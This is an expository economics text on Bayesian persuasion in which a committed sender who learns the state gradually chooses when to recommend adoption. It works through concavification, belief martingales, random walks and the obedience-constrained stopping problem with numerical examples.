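# Dynamic persuasion by an impatient sender who learns the state over time

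## Persuasion by a sender who commits to what she will disclose

Bayesian persuasion is the part of economic theory that studies how one person can influence a rational person's decision through the information he receives. A sender sets up a source of information, such as a laboratory test or a grading scheme. A receiver, who knows how the source works, sees the result, revises his beliefs and then acts. The sender can influence him only through this information, and cannot pay him, threaten him or change what the decision is worth to him. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) gave the subject its present form in *Bayesian Persuasion*, and economists have since applied it to bank stress tests, school grades and medical research.

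*Persuading while Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025) studies a sender who wants people to adopt a new product as early as possible but learns only gradually whether it is any good. Before learning anything, she commits to a policy for what she will disclose and when. This problem extends an older, simpler one with a single date and a sender who can know everything, and most of the tools come from that earlier problem.

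### One date, one recommendation

Suppose a new product's quality is either high or low. Nobody knows which, and the quality does not change. Economists call this unknown quality the *state*, which equals 1 if quality is high and 0 if it is low. Everyone starts with the same probability that quality is high, called the *prior* and written π. After seeing some evidence, a person updates this probability to the *posterior*. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is the probability that quality is high and the evidence appears, divided by the probability that the evidence appears.

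Arieli and colleagues give the receiver a payoff of 0 for declining the product, 1 for adopting a good one and a loss of l/(1 − l) for adopting a bad one. If he thinks quality is high with probability x, his expected payoff from adopting is x − (1 − x) · l/(1 − l), which is zero at x = l and positive above it. So l is his *adoption threshold*, the lowest probability of high quality at which he adopts. It lies above the prior, since otherwise he would adopt without persuasion. The sender wants him to adopt whether quality is high or low.

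Let π = 1/2 and l = 0.72, and suppose the sender can learn the quality for certain. If she discloses nothing, the receiver's belief stays at 1/2 and he declines. If she discloses everything, he adopts when quality is high, which happens with probability 0.5. She does better by always recommending adoption when quality is high and recommending it with probability 7/18 when quality is low. For example, if 18 of 36 products are good, she recommends all the good ones and 7 of the bad ones. A receiver who hears a recommendation then has a posterior of 18/25 = 0.72, which is just enough for him to adopt. The probability of adoption is therefore 25/36, or about 0.694.

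No policy achieves a higher probability of adoption. Products are good with probability π, so the receiver adopts a good product with probability at most π. At least a share l of the products he adopts must be good, or he would refuse. So l times the probability of adoption is at most π, and the probability of adoption is at most π/l, here 0.5/0.72. The requirement that a recommendation leave the receiver's belief at l or above is called the *obedience constraint*.

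The sender gains nothing from using more messages than "adopt" and "do not adopt". Every message leads to some action, so it can be labelled with that action, as Bergemann and Morris (2019) argue in *Information Design* for a much wider class of problems. Two messages that both lead to adoption can be merged without loss, because the average of two beliefs above l is also above l.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's example has the same arithmetic. A prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially believes the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and she convicts if that probability reaches 0.5. The best investigation for the prosecutor incriminates all of the guilty and three in seven of the innocent, so the judge convicts with probability 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. She does this even though she knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor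 chose the investigation to get convictions.

The receiver reasons correctly, yet the advice is worth nothing to him. In the product example he gains 1 from adopting a good product and loses 18/7 from adopting a bad one, so over the 36 products his 18 gains and 7 losses cancel. Under full disclosure he would have gained 1/2 per product on average. The sender deliberately leaves him indifferent, because if a recommendation left him strictly above the threshold, she could recommend a few more bad products and he would still adopt. She recommends every good product, since each one adds an adoption and lets her recommend more bad ones. When she does not recommend a product, he therefore knows it is bad.

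### Choosing beliefs directly

The receiver's possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, average to the prior, whatever source of information the sender sets up. In the example, 25/36 × 0.72 + 11/36 × 0 = 1/2. If the average were higher than the prior, he would expect his belief to rise, and he should already have raised it.

The game theorists Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler proved the converse, known as the splitting lemma, which states that any distribution of posteriors with mean π can be produced by some signal. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, gives a one-line proof. Suppose the sender wants each posterior pₛ to occur with probability λₛ. She can send message s with probability λₛpₛ/π in the high state and λₛ(1 − pₛ)/(1 − π) in the low state. These probabilities add up to one in each state because the posteriors average to π, and by Bayes'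 rule the receiver's posterior after message s is pₛ. With p = 0.72 and λ = 25/36, she sends the message with probability 1 in the high state and 7/18 in the low state, which is the policy above.

By the lemma, the sender can choose the receiver's beliefs directly instead of choosing messages. Her payoff, graphed against the receiver's posterior x, is 0 below l and 1 from l onward. If she splits π into two posteriors, her average payoff is the height at π of the straight line joining the points on the graph above those posteriors, so she wants the highest such line. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that, in general, her best payoff is the value at π of the smallest concave function on or above the graph, a construction called *concavification*. For the product, that function rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = l and is flat afterward, so its height at π is π/l when π ≤ l. Where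 the payoff graph is already concave, no such line rises above it, and the sender does as well by disclosing nothing.

*Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) traces the method to work for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency between 1966 and 1968, when Aumann, Maschler and others studied whether American negotiating tactics might reveal something about the American arsenal. The method stayed within the theory of repeated games for decades before it was applied to persuasion.

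### When the sender's own evidence is imperfect

So far the sender could learn the quality for certain. With weaker evidence, she cannot make the receiver surer than she is herself, so she cannot produce every distribution of beliefs that the splitting lemma allows. Describing exactly which ones she can produce requires a way of comparing bodies of evidence.

A person who learns nothing keeps her belief at 1/2, while a test might move it to 1/4 or 3/4 with equal probability. Both distributions of posteriors have mean 1/2, but the second is more spread out. Formally, one distribution is a *mean-preserving spread* of another if it results from splitting each posterior in the other into posteriors that average back to it. The test splits 1/2 into 1/4 and 3/4. A second, conclusive test would split 3/4 into 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 with probability 1/4, and would split 1/4 into 1 with probability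 1/4 and 0 with probability 3/4.

A distribution that is a mean-preserving spread of another is more informative in the *Blackwell order*. Everyone who has to act on the evidence does at least as well with the more informative distribution, whatever their payoffs. The classic treatment is Blackwell (1953), *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*.

Many pairs of tests cannot be ranked by informativeness. A test that leads to a posterior of 0.6 with probability 5/6 and 0 with probability 1/6 also has an average posterior of 1/2. A receiver with threshold 0.72 prefers the test that leads to 1/4 or 3/4, because 0.6 is too low to make him adopt. A receiver who adopts unless the probability of high quality falls below 0.1 prefers the new test, because only a posterior of 0 would stop him. *A Rothschild-Stiglitz Approach to Bayesian Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) makes such cases easy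 to spot by representing each distribution of posteriors by the integral of its cumulative distribution function from 0 up to x. A more informative distribution has an integral at least as large at every x. The curves for these two tests cross, since the new test has the larger integral at x = 0.25 (0.042 versus 0) and the smaller one at x = 0.6 (0.1 versus 0.175).

A sender can add noise to her evidence or withhold some of it, but she cannot give the receiver more information than she has. She can therefore induce a distribution of the receiver's posteriors if and only if the distribution of her own posteriors is a mean-preserving spread of it.

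Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest fitting such a sender into the basic theory by treating the result of the best evidence she can get as the state. Suppose her test moves the probability of high quality to 1/4 or 3/4. A receiver who thinks the result was favourable with probability h gives high quality a probability of 1/4 + h/2, which reaches 0.72 only at h = 0.94. The earlier formula, with 0.94 as the threshold and 1/2 as the prior, then gives a maximum adoption probability of 0.5/0.94 = 25/47, or about 0.532. This is about 16 percentage points lower than with full knowledge. The method is this easy only because the test has two results. With many possible results, the graph has too many dimensions to draw, and concavification no longer makes the solution easy to see.

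### What commitment buys

All of this depends on *commitment*, meaning that the sender fixes her disclosure policy before she learns anything and cannot depart from it. Bergemann and Morris stress this timing because it separates persuasion from cheap talk, in which the sender chooses her message after seeing the state.

Of the 36 products, the sender's policy passes over 11 bad ones that she would like to recommend. If she were free to recommend them and could not prove her claims, the receiver would expect her to recommend everything. A recommendation would then leave his belief that the product is good at 1/2, and he would never adopt, so her ability to commit is worth the whole 0.694.

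Commitment is a strong assumption, though some institutions come close to it. Kamenica and Gentzkow point to the US Supreme Court's rule in *Brady v. Maryland* that prosecutors must disclose evidence favourable to the accused, and to the major medical journals' policy of considering a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. A school that publishes its grading policy binds itself in a similar way, and it may do so while knowing every student's ability. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that, without such institutions, no form of communication can bring the sender more than she would gain with commitment. She may often be able to gain just as much, since Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, find that under general conditions a sender who gathers evidence privately and can disclose it verifiably gets the same payoff with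 no commitment power.

Renault, Solan and Vieille (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Information Provision*, describe two interpretations of a committed sender. In the first, she observes the state and has committed to a rule for reporting on it. In the second, she does not observe the state and chooses an experiment whose outcome everyone sees. The two are equivalent at a single date. When the sender learns gradually, it matters whether she alone sees the evidence, as she does in *Persuading while Learning*, because she can withhold private evidence and use it later.

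### Impatience

With several dates, the sender also has to weigh early adoption against late adoption. A *discount factor* δ between 0 and 1 usually represents this tradeoff. A payoff one period later counts δ times as much as the same payoff now, so a lower δ means a more impatient sender. If receivers first adopt at date t, her payoff is δ^(t−1). With δ = 0.9, adoption from date 3 is worth 0.81.

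Even a patient sender may discount later adoption if receivers arrive over time. Suppose that 10 percent of receivers arrive at date 1, 9 percent at date 2, and so on, with each group a tenth smaller than the last. Once one group adopts, all later groups do too, so a sender who first secures adoption at date 3 loses the first 19 percent of receivers and gets the remaining 81 percent. Arieli and colleagues allow the sender's payoff to fall over time in any pattern, and treat discounting as the leading case.

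A sender who knows the state from the outset gains nothing from the later dates. Her recommendations must satisfy the obedience constraint at every date, so the probability that adoption ever occurs still cannot exceed π/l. She can reach this bound at date 1, and delay would only lower her payoff.

Arieli and colleagues consider a government that wants people to be vaccinated early against COVID-19 whether the vaccine is moderately or highly effective. Individuals will accept the vaccine only if they think it is likely enough to be highly effective. The government receives trial results gradually and has to decide how to disclose them while it is still learning.

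At the first date the sender has only weak evidence, so she can persuade less often than a fully informed sender could. She will have better evidence later, but adoption will be worth less to her by then. If she recommends adoption today, she also gives up the chance to combine today's favourable beliefs with tomorrow's results. The question is how the best disclosure policy changes when the sender does not yet know the state and wants adoption soon.

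## How the sender's beliefs evolve as evidence arrives

In the model of Arieli and colleagues, the sender receives one signal at each date, such as a batch of trial results, and updates her belief that the product is good. Xₜ is her posterior after t signals, and X₀ is the prior π. The receivers know when signals will come and how accurate each one is, but only the sender sees the results.

### Beliefs that stay level on average

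The rule that posteriors average to the prior applies at every date, with the sender's current belief as the prior. Suppose her next signal takes the value s with probability P(s), after which her posterior is P(high | s). Her average posterior tomorrow is the sum over s of P(s) × P(high | s). Each term is the probability that quality is high and the signal is s, so their sum is the probability that quality is high, which is her belief today. Thus E[Xₜ₊₁ | X₁, …, Xₜ] = Xₜ, and her beliefs form a *martingale*, a random sequence whose expected next value, given its history, always equals its present value.

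The rule constrains only the average, so a sender's belief may be far more likely to rise than to fall, as long as the rises are smaller than the falls.

### A sequence with two signals

Let π = 1/2. Each of the two signals is either favourable or unfavourable. The first matches the true quality with probability 3/4 and the second with probability 4/5. Given the quality, the two signals' errors are independent.

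The sender's belief is easier to update when written as odds, the probability that quality is high divided by the probability that it is low. A belief of 1/2 has odds of 1, and a belief of 3/4 has odds of 3. By Bayes' rule, a favourable signal with accuracy a multiplies the odds by a/(1 − a), and an unfavourable one divides them by the same number.

The first signal therefore moves the odds from 1 to either 3 or 1/3, so X₁ is 3/4 or 1/4, with probability 1/2 each. The second signal multiplies or divides the odds by 4, so odds of 3 become 12 or 3/4, and odds of 1/3 become 4/3 or 1/12. If the sender's belief is 3/4 after the first signal, her second signal is favourable with probability 3/4 × 4/5 + 1/4 × 1/5 = 0.65. The first term is the probability that quality is high and the signal is right, and the second is the probability that quality is low and the signal is wrong.

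| First signal | X₁ | Second signal | X₂ | Probability of this path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 3/4 | Favourable | 12/13 | 0.325 |
| Favourable | 3/4 | Unfavourable | 3/7 | 0.175 |
| Unfavourable | 1/4 | Favourable | 4/7 | 0.175 |
| Unfavourable | 1/4 | Unfavourable | 1/13 | 0.325 |

The martingale property holds at each value of X₁, since 0.65 × 12/13 + 0.35 × 3/7 = 3/4 and 0.35 × 4/7 + 0.65 × 1/13 = 1/4. From 3/4, the sender's belief rises almost twice as often as it falls, but it rises by only 0.17, compared with 0.32 for a fall. When the signals conflict, her belief leans toward the second because it is more accurate. A favourable result followed by an unfavourable one leaves her at 3/7, slightly more pessimistic than when she started.

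With an adoption threshold of 0.72, a receiver who saw all the sender's evidence would adopt only at the beliefs 3/4 and 12/13. Arieli and colleagues use this sequence of beliefs to show that the sender may do best to persuade at once, to wait, or to do some of each, depending on how much she values later adoption.

### Kernels

The distribution of X₁ and a *kernel* σ together fully describe the sequence above. For each posterior x that the sender may hold today, σ(x) is a probability distribution with mean x over tomorrow's posteriors. In the example, σ(3/4) puts probability 0.65 on 12/13 and 0.35 on 3/7.

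When the sender's belief is x and the signal has accuracy a, the kernel has two outcomes. A favourable signal arrives with probability u = xa + (1 − x)(1 − a) and raises the belief to xa/u. An unfavourable one arrives with probability 1 − u and lowers the belief to x(1 − a)/(1 − u). The expected new belief is xa + x(1 − a) = x.

Multiplying the probability of each posterior today by the probabilities in its row of the kernel, then adding the products for each posterior tomorrow, gives tomorrow's distribution. For example, the posterior 12/13 has probability 0.5 × 0.65 = 0.325. Repeating the calculation with each date's kernel gives the distribution at any later date.

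This procedure works only if the current posterior contains everything about the past that helps predict the next one. A martingale with this property is *Markovian*, and Arieli and colleagues assume it throughout. Posteriors based on independent signals that arrive on a fixed schedule have this property, since Bayes' rule needs only the current odds and the new signal, but posteriors based on other evidence may not. *Suspense and Surprise* (Ely, Frankel and Kamenica, 2015) plots each player's chance of winning, estimated from the score, during the semifinals of the 2011 US Open tennis tournament. Two matches might both stand at even chances after 200 points, one in a deciding tie-break and the other early in its last set. The next point will move the chances much more in the tie-break, so a spectator who knows only that the chances are even cannot tell how far that point is likely to move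 them. Two vaccine trials could differ in the same way if one were close to its final analysis.

A model can specify kernels directly, without describing the trials behind them, because Ely and colleagues show that every Markovian belief martingale can be produced by some sequence of signals. They apply the splitting lemma at each date, using each posterior as the prior for the next split.

### How far evidence can move a belief

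In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) measure the movement of a belief by the sum of its squared changes. They measure the uncertainty in a belief x by x(1 − x), which is greatest at 1/2 and zero when x is 0 or 1. They prove that a Bayesian's expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in her uncertainty. Because her average belief never changes, this fall also equals the increase in the variance of her posterior.

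Expanding the square gives E[(Xₜ₊₁ − Xₜ)²] = E[Xₜ₊₁²] − 2E[Xₜ₊₁Xₜ] + E[Xₜ²]. The martingale property implies that E[Xₜ₊₁Xₜ] = E[Xₜ²], so the right-hand side is E[Xₜ₊₁²] − E[Xₜ²], which is the increase in variance.

In the two-signal sequence, the first signal always moves the belief by 1/4, so the expected squared movement is 0.0625, which equals the variance of X₁. The second signal adds 0.65 × (9/52)² + 0.35 × (9/28)², or about 0.056, whichever value X₁ has taken. The total is about 0.118, which matches the variance of X₂ computed directly as 0.65 × (11/26)² + 0.35 × (1/14)².

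A sender who eventually learns the truth ends with a posterior of 0 or 1, whose variance is π(1 − π) = 0.25. Her expected squared movement over any number of signals therefore cannot exceed 0.25. The first signal accounts for a quarter of this maximum, and the two signals together account for 47 percent. Strong early evidence leaves less for later evidence to add, which affects whether waiting is worthwhile.

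Squaring is convenient here but not essential. Frankel and Kamenica (2019) show in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* that if a measure of information corresponds to the value of news in some decision problem, the average information generated by news equals the average reduction in the matching measure of uncertainty.

People follow the rule only roughly. Augenblick and Rabin studied more than 3,000 forecasters who gave probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20 percent more movement than reduction in uncertainty. For sports events on the prediction market Betfair, the two were close to equal on average once they had removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise. The theory's Bayesian receivers probably behave more like a market than like an individual.

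### Evidence that settles the question or says nothing

Some evidence is either decisive or worthless, such as a trial that either answers the question or collapses for unrelated reasons. Arieli and colleagues represent it by a signal that reveals the quality with probability q and otherwise contains no information. A sender with posterior x moves to 1 with probability qx, moves to 0 with probability q(1 − x), and stays at x with probability 1 − q. The mean of the new posterior is qx + (1 − q)x = x. The expected squared movement is qx(1 − x), so the signal removes on average a share q of the remaining uncertainty.

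In their example, the sender sees this signal second. The first signal is a number s between 0 and 1, with density 2s if quality is high and 2(1 − s) if it is low. When the prior is 1/2, Bayes' rule makes her posterior s, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. After the second signal, her posterior is 0 with probability q/2, 1 with probability q/2, and still uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 with probability 1 − q. The variance of her posterior rises from 1/12 to 1/12 + q/6, which reaches the maximum of 1/4 when q = 1.

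Two signals that move the sender's belief by the same expected squared amount can differ greatly in how useful they are for persuasion. Suppose her belief is 3/4. A signal that reveals the state with probability 27/91 and otherwise reveals nothing has the same expected squared movement as a binary signal with accuracy 4/5. Her posterior is at least 0.72 with probability 0.65 after the binary signal and 0.926 after the reveal-or-nothing signal, because the latter usually leaves her belief unchanged.

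An empty result leaves her belief unchanged only because it is equally likely whether the product is good or bad. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, a politician will win an election if he commits no gaffe in the last three days, and he has a 1/2 chance of a gaffe each day. His chance of winning starts at 1/8, and a first day without a gaffe doubles it to 1/4.

Uneventful periods can also be bad news, or a mix of good and bad news. In *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026), an agent works on a project that may succeed in any period, and if the project is bad, he may also find proof of this. Going a period without a success lowers his belief that the project is good, while going without a finding raises it. Suppose a good project succeeds with probability 0.3 per period and a bad one with probability 0.1. Then a period with neither event raises his belief if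 a bad project produces a finding with probability above 2/9, and lowers it if the probability is below 2/9.

### Learning in small steps

When results come in steadily and none is decisive, a *random walk on a grid* is a natural description. The possible beliefs form a list in increasing order, and at each date the sender's posterior moves from its current point zᵢ to a neighbour, either zᵢ₊₁ above or zᵢ₋₁ below. The martingale property determines how likely each step is. If p is the probability of a step up, then pzᵢ₊₁ + (1 − p)zᵢ₋₁ must equal zᵢ, so

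p = (zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁)/(zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₋₁),

and the probability of a step down is (zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ)/(zᵢ₊₁ − zᵢ₋₁). On an evenly spaced grid both are 1/2. On an uneven grid the sender is more likely to move to the nearer neighbour. If the grid has a highest or lowest point, a sender who reaches it stays there.

Repeated binary signals of equal accuracy a make the sender's belief a random walk on a grid. Each favourable signal multiplies the odds by a/(1 − a) and each unfavourable one divides them by it, so the belief depends only on k, the number of favourable signals minus the number of unfavourable ones. Starting from 1/2, the posterior is aᵏ/(aᵏ + (1 − a)ᵏ). With accuracy 3/4, the grid around 1/2 is 1/28, 1/10, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 9/10, 27/28, and it continues toward 0 and 1 without reaching them.

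At a belief of 3/4, the formula for p gives a probability of (0.75 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.625 for a step up. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since a favourable signal has probability 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.625. The sequence with accuracies of 3/4 and 4/5 is not a walk of this kind, because conflicting signals move the sender's belief to 3/7 or 4/7, not back to 1/2.

The expected squared change in the sender's belief from a grid point is the product of the gaps to the two neighbouring points. This is 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 at 1/2 and 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0375 at 3/4. The steps shrink toward either end of the grid because a confident sender learns little from one more signal of the same accuracy.

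Evenly spaced grids are easier to calculate with, but they require the sender's evidence to change with her belief, unlike the results of repeating the same trial. Suppose the belief always moves up or down by 0.05. At 1/2, the signal must have accuracy 0.55. At 0.9, it must be favourable with probability 0.53 if quality is high and 0.25 if quality is low. The expected squared movement is 0.0025 at every date until she is certain. The squared distance from 1/2 to certainty is 0.25, so a sender who starts at 1/2 needs 100 dates on average to learn the truth.

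Arieli and colleagues approximate the vaccination case with random walks, which they describe as the discrete version of the Brownian motion that several earlier models assume. They also prove that a more informed sender keeps her advantage from one date to the next under both random walks and independent signals, which matters when she chooses which beliefs to use for persuasion.

### What the receivers believe

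At each date, a receiver knows the sender's policy and everything she has disclosed so far. His belief is the average of the posteriors she might hold given that information. His beliefs form a martingale for the same reason hers do, but a coarser one, because he never knows more than she does. The sender cannot influence how evidence changes her own posteriors, but her policy determines how much of that change the receivers see.

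In the two-signal example with a threshold of 0.72, if the sender uses the policy that is best for date 1 alone, she secures adoption at that date with probability 25/47. She recommends adoption whenever her posterior is 3/4, and with probability 3/47 when it is 1/4. A receiver who hears the recommendation then has a belief of exactly 0.72, while the sender's own belief is either 3/4 or 1/4.

The sender has also committed to repeating the recommendation at date 2, whatever the second signal is. The date-2 receiver learns nothing from the repetition, so his belief is still 0.72 and he adopts too. By then the sender's own belief has moved to 12/13, 3/7, 4/7 or 1/13. With probability 0.389 it is below the threshold, and she would no longer adopt if she had the receiver's payoffs.

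The sender's silence leaves the receivers' beliefs unchanged only if she would have been silent whatever she had learned. Suppose she announces a favourable first result half of the time and otherwise says nothing. She is then silent with probability 0.75, and in one-third of those cases she is hiding a favourable result. A receiver who hears nothing lowers his belief from 1/2 to 1/3 × 3/4 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 5/12. If she always announced favourable results, silence would reveal an unfavourable one and lower his belief to 1/4. She needs commitment to make her silence uninformative, since without it he would wonder what she was hiding.

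*Beeps* (Ely 2016) contains a similar calculation. Emails arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each sets off a beep with probability z. Someone who has heard no beep by time t should believe that an email is waiting with probability 1 − e^(−λ(1−z)t). With one email an hour on average, this probability is 0.63 after an hour if emails never cause a beep, 0.39 if half of them do and 0 if all of them do.

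The product's quality is fixed, so the receiver's belief about it stays the same when he learns nothing new, although he becomes less sure of what the sender now knows. One successful recommendation is therefore enough. In the email example, new emails keep arriving, so the worker's belief that one is waiting rises even when silence is uninformative. Renault and colleagues also study a changing state, so they distinguish the investor's belief after one message from his belief just before the next. If quality switched between high and low with probability 0.1 each period, a receiver who put probability 0.72 on high quality today would put 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.28 × 0.1 = 0.676 on it tomorrow without hearing anything, and the sender would have to persuade him again.

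### Evidence the sender can store

In this model, the sender receives private signals at no cost, on a schedule that does not depend on what she discloses. Together, these assumptions let her accumulate evidence. In several earlier models, as Arieli and colleagues point out, both sides see the evidence as it arrives, so the sender has nothing to withhold.

In the two-signal sequence, the sender gains by storing the first result. If that result is public and unfavourable, the receivers' belief falls to 1/4, and even a favourable second result raises it only to 4/7, below the threshold of 0.72. If the first result is private, she can say nothing about it at date 1 and recommend adoption at date 2 whenever the second result is favourable. Her posterior is then 12/13 if the first result was also favourable (probability 0.325) and 4/7 if it was not (probability 0.175). Receivers cannot tell these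 cases apart, so their belief is (0.3 + 0.1)/0.5 = 0.8, and they adopt even when the first result was unfavourable.

The assumption that learning does not depend on disclosure is questionable in the vaccination case, because the number of people vaccinated may itself affect what the government learns. Arieli and colleagues acknowledge this effect in a footnote but neglect it, assuming that evidence will come from other sources regardless of uptake. They also mention a two-period pricing model by Guo, He and Liu in which a buyer learns more about a product the more he consumes.

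Within the model, the omission barely affects the sender's learning. All receivers have the same threshold, so nobody is vaccinated before the first recommendation, and after it she needs no more evidence. The omission matters more after that recommendation, because vaccinated people and their doctors would see how well the vaccine works, and later receivers' beliefs would change whether or not the government disclosed anything. Since her policy leaves receivers exactly at the threshold, even slightly unfavourable news from the vaccinated would stop adoption. If some people had lower thresholds than others, early uptake would speed up her learning, which would give her a reason, absent from the model, to persuade people early.

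## Disclosure as a choice of when to recommend adoption

In the model of Arieli and colleagues, the sender cannot speed up her learning, and the receivers learn only what she discloses. Although she could publish raw results, summaries or hints, or say nothing for a year and then publish everything, she loses nothing by limiting herself to a single recommendation to adopt. Her problem is then to choose when to make it.

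### Players and payoffs

The model has T dates, and T may be infinite. At each date the sender sees one signal and makes a public disclosure. A receiver, or a group of identical receivers, then arrives. He sees everything the sender has disclosed so far, decides whether to adopt, and leaves. His payoffs at every date are the same as in the one-date problem, so he adopts if his belief is at least l.

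Each receiver leaves after one decision, so he never considers waiting for further results. Farhadi and Teneketzis (2020), in *Dynamic Information Design*, point out that a sequence of such receivers is equivalent to one receiver who cares only about the present date. A receiver who looks ahead is harder to analyse, they explain, because a promise to disclose more tomorrow affects what he does today. With short-lived receivers, the sender can check each date's decision separately. Arieli and colleagues argue that a single patient receiver would make no difference here, because the sender can commit to disclosing nothing more once the receiver is willing to adopt, so the receiver would gain nothing by waiting.

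The sender is present at all T dates. She receives wₜ if adoption first occurs at date t, and nothing if it never occurs. The payoff wₜ falls over time, for example as δ^(t−1). If receivers arrive over time, wₜ − wₜ₊₁ is the share who arrive at date t. With two dates and δ = 0.9, a tenth arrive at date 1 and nine-tenths at date 2.

### From any disclosure to a single recommendation

A disclosure policy can send a different message for every history of results and earlier messages. For any such policy, let τ be the date at which a receiver first adopts. We can replace the policy with a simpler one in which the sender privately works out when the first adoption would have occurred under the original, says "do not adopt" until then, and says "adopt" at that date and every later one.

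The receiver at date τ still adopts, because merging messages that would each have persuaded him leaves his belief at or above l, as in the single-date case.

Later receivers adopt too, because they have the same information as the first adopter. Under the elaborate policy, the sender may have kept disclosing information and lost some of them after bad news. If she instead keeps recommending adoption whatever she learns, they all adopt and she collects the full wₜ.

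Receivers who arrive before the recommendation still decline. The prior, which is below l, is an average of the beliefs of receivers who have heard the recommendation and those who have not. The first group's beliefs are at least l, so the second group's must be below l. The simpler policy therefore needs no separate condition to make "do not adopt" credible, and it gives the sender at least as high a payoff as the elaborate one.

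*Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) traces this kind of simplification to work by Forges and Myerson in 1986. In its model, a single agent decides when to stop gathering information and act, and the paper merges all messages that would lead him to continue into one instruction to continue. Because he can stop early, the model needs a condition at each date that makes continuing worth his while, which is unnecessary when receivers are short-lived.

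Silence after adoption can be optimal for the sender even when quality is not fixed. In the model of Renault and colleagues, where the state changes, the advisor does best to reveal nothing while the investor is willing to invest. Disclosure cannot raise the advisor's current payoff, which is already at its maximum, and he can reveal tomorrow anything he might reveal today.

### A stopping rule with a condition on the average

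A policy is now a *randomised stopping rule*. For each date t and each history of posteriors x₁, …, xₜ, it gives the probability τₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) that the sender recommends adoption at t, given that she has not done so before. In the two-signal example, the best policy for date 1 alone sets τ₁ to 1 at a posterior of 3/4 and to 3/47 at a posterior of 1/4.

A receiver who hears the first recommendation at date t knows only that τ = t, so he adopts if

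E[Xₜ | τ = t] ≥ l.

This is the obedience constraint, and it applies separately at every date on which the sender might recommend adoption. She chooses the rule that maximises the sum over t of wₜ × P(τ = t), subject to these constraints.

The constraint separates this from an ordinary stopping problem, such as deciding when to sell a house, where the seller can compare each offer with waiting. The sender has to consider her posteriors together, because only the average posterior at which she recommends adoption has to reach the threshold. Whether she may recommend adoption at a posterior of 1/4, for example, depends on how often she does so at 3/4. Without the constraint, she would recommend adoption at date 1.

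*Best Garbling is No Garbling* (Urgun and Whitmeyer, 2025) studies a related continuous-time model. A sender watches a noisy stream of evidence, chooses how much noise to add before the public sees it, and chooses when to stop, at which point the receiver acts. Under the paper's conditions, which include a convex cost of delay for the sender, her best choice is to add no noise. The receiver's belief when she stops then equals her own, so she persuades only by choosing when to stop. The sender in *Persuading while Learning* reveals less, because she can give the same recommendation at posteriors on both sides of the threshold, and the receiver responds to their average.

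Each posterior x contributes x − l to the average, which is a surplus if x is above the threshold l and a deficit if x is below it. The sender meets the constraint at date t if the total surplus is at least as large as the total deficit.

### Why the constraint binds

Under the best policy, the surplus is exactly used up, so every first adopter is indifferent. In the two-signal example, a sender who waits for date 2 and recommends adoption after every favourable second result leaves receivers with a belief of 0.8. This is above the threshold of 0.72, so she can also recommend adoption in some less favourable cases. The best of these has a posterior of 3/7. Recommending adoption there with probability 40/51 raises the probability of adoption from 0.5 to 65/102, or about 0.637, and lowers the receivers' belief to exactly 0.72.

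When later dates remain, it is less obvious that the sender should use up the surplus, because recommending adoption today removes cases she might have used tomorrow. Arieli and colleagues observe only that she could recommend adoption more often and still satisfy the constraint. We can complete the argument by having her also recommend adoption in a small random share, say 1 percent, of the cases in which she would have stayed silent. Every later date then has 1 percent fewer cases of every kind, so the averages at those dates do not change and later receivers still obey.

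The 1 percent now adopts today. Under the old plan, some of it would have adopted later, and some would never have adopted because the silent cases have an average belief below l, which is too low for all of them to be persuaded. The change therefore always raises her payoff. Arieli and colleagues make the same point in their 2024 version, where they say that a sender who leaves slack in the constraint gives away information "for free".

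### Following the mass

A stopping rule that depends on whole histories is hard to optimise, so Arieli and colleagues reformulate the problem in terms of *mass*, the probability that the sender has not yet recommended adoption, distributed over her possible posteriors.

Date t begins with a mass μₜ. At date 1 this is simply the distribution of her first posterior, with a total of 1. She removes a part νₜ, which is the mass on which she recommends adoption at that date. She cannot remove more than is there at any posterior, so νₜ ≤ μₜ, and the average posterior in νₜ must be at least l. At the optimum it equals l. What she leaves behind moves on through the kernel:

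μₜ₊₁ = σₜ(μₜ − νₜ).

The total removed at date t, |νₜ|, is the probability that the sender first recommends adoption at that date, so her payoff is the sum over t of wₜ|νₜ|.

Arieli and colleagues prove that the two formulations are equivalent. Every obedient stopping rule yields such a sequence of masses, where μₜ is the distribution of the sender's posterior over the cases still open at t and νₜ is the distribution over the cases that end at t. Conversely, given the masses, she can recommend adoption at posterior x with probability νₜ(x)/μₜ(x), the fraction of the mass at x that she removes. This rule needs only her current posterior because the martingale is Markovian.

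### The linear program

If the sender has finitely many possible posteriors x₁, …, xₙ and finitely many dates, the mass formulation is a *linear program*: a problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear constraints. Let mₜ(i) be the mass at xᵢ when date t begins, rₜ(i) the amount removed, and Pₜ(i, j) the probability that the kernel takes xᵢ to xⱼ. The program is to maximise

Σₜ wₜ Σᵢ rₜ(i)

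subject to

- 0 ≤ rₜ(i) ≤ mₜ(i) for every date and posterior,
- Σᵢ (xᵢ − l) rₜ(i) ≥ 0 for every date,
- mₜ₊₁(j) = Σᵢ Pₜ(i, j) (mₜ(i) − rₜ(i)) for every date before the last.

The obedience constraint is a condition on an average, which is a ratio, so multiplying both sides by the total mass removed gives the linear condition in the second line. Renault and colleagues already study the one-date case of this program, in which an advisor chooses the largest part of the investor's belief on which investing has a nonnegative expected payoff.

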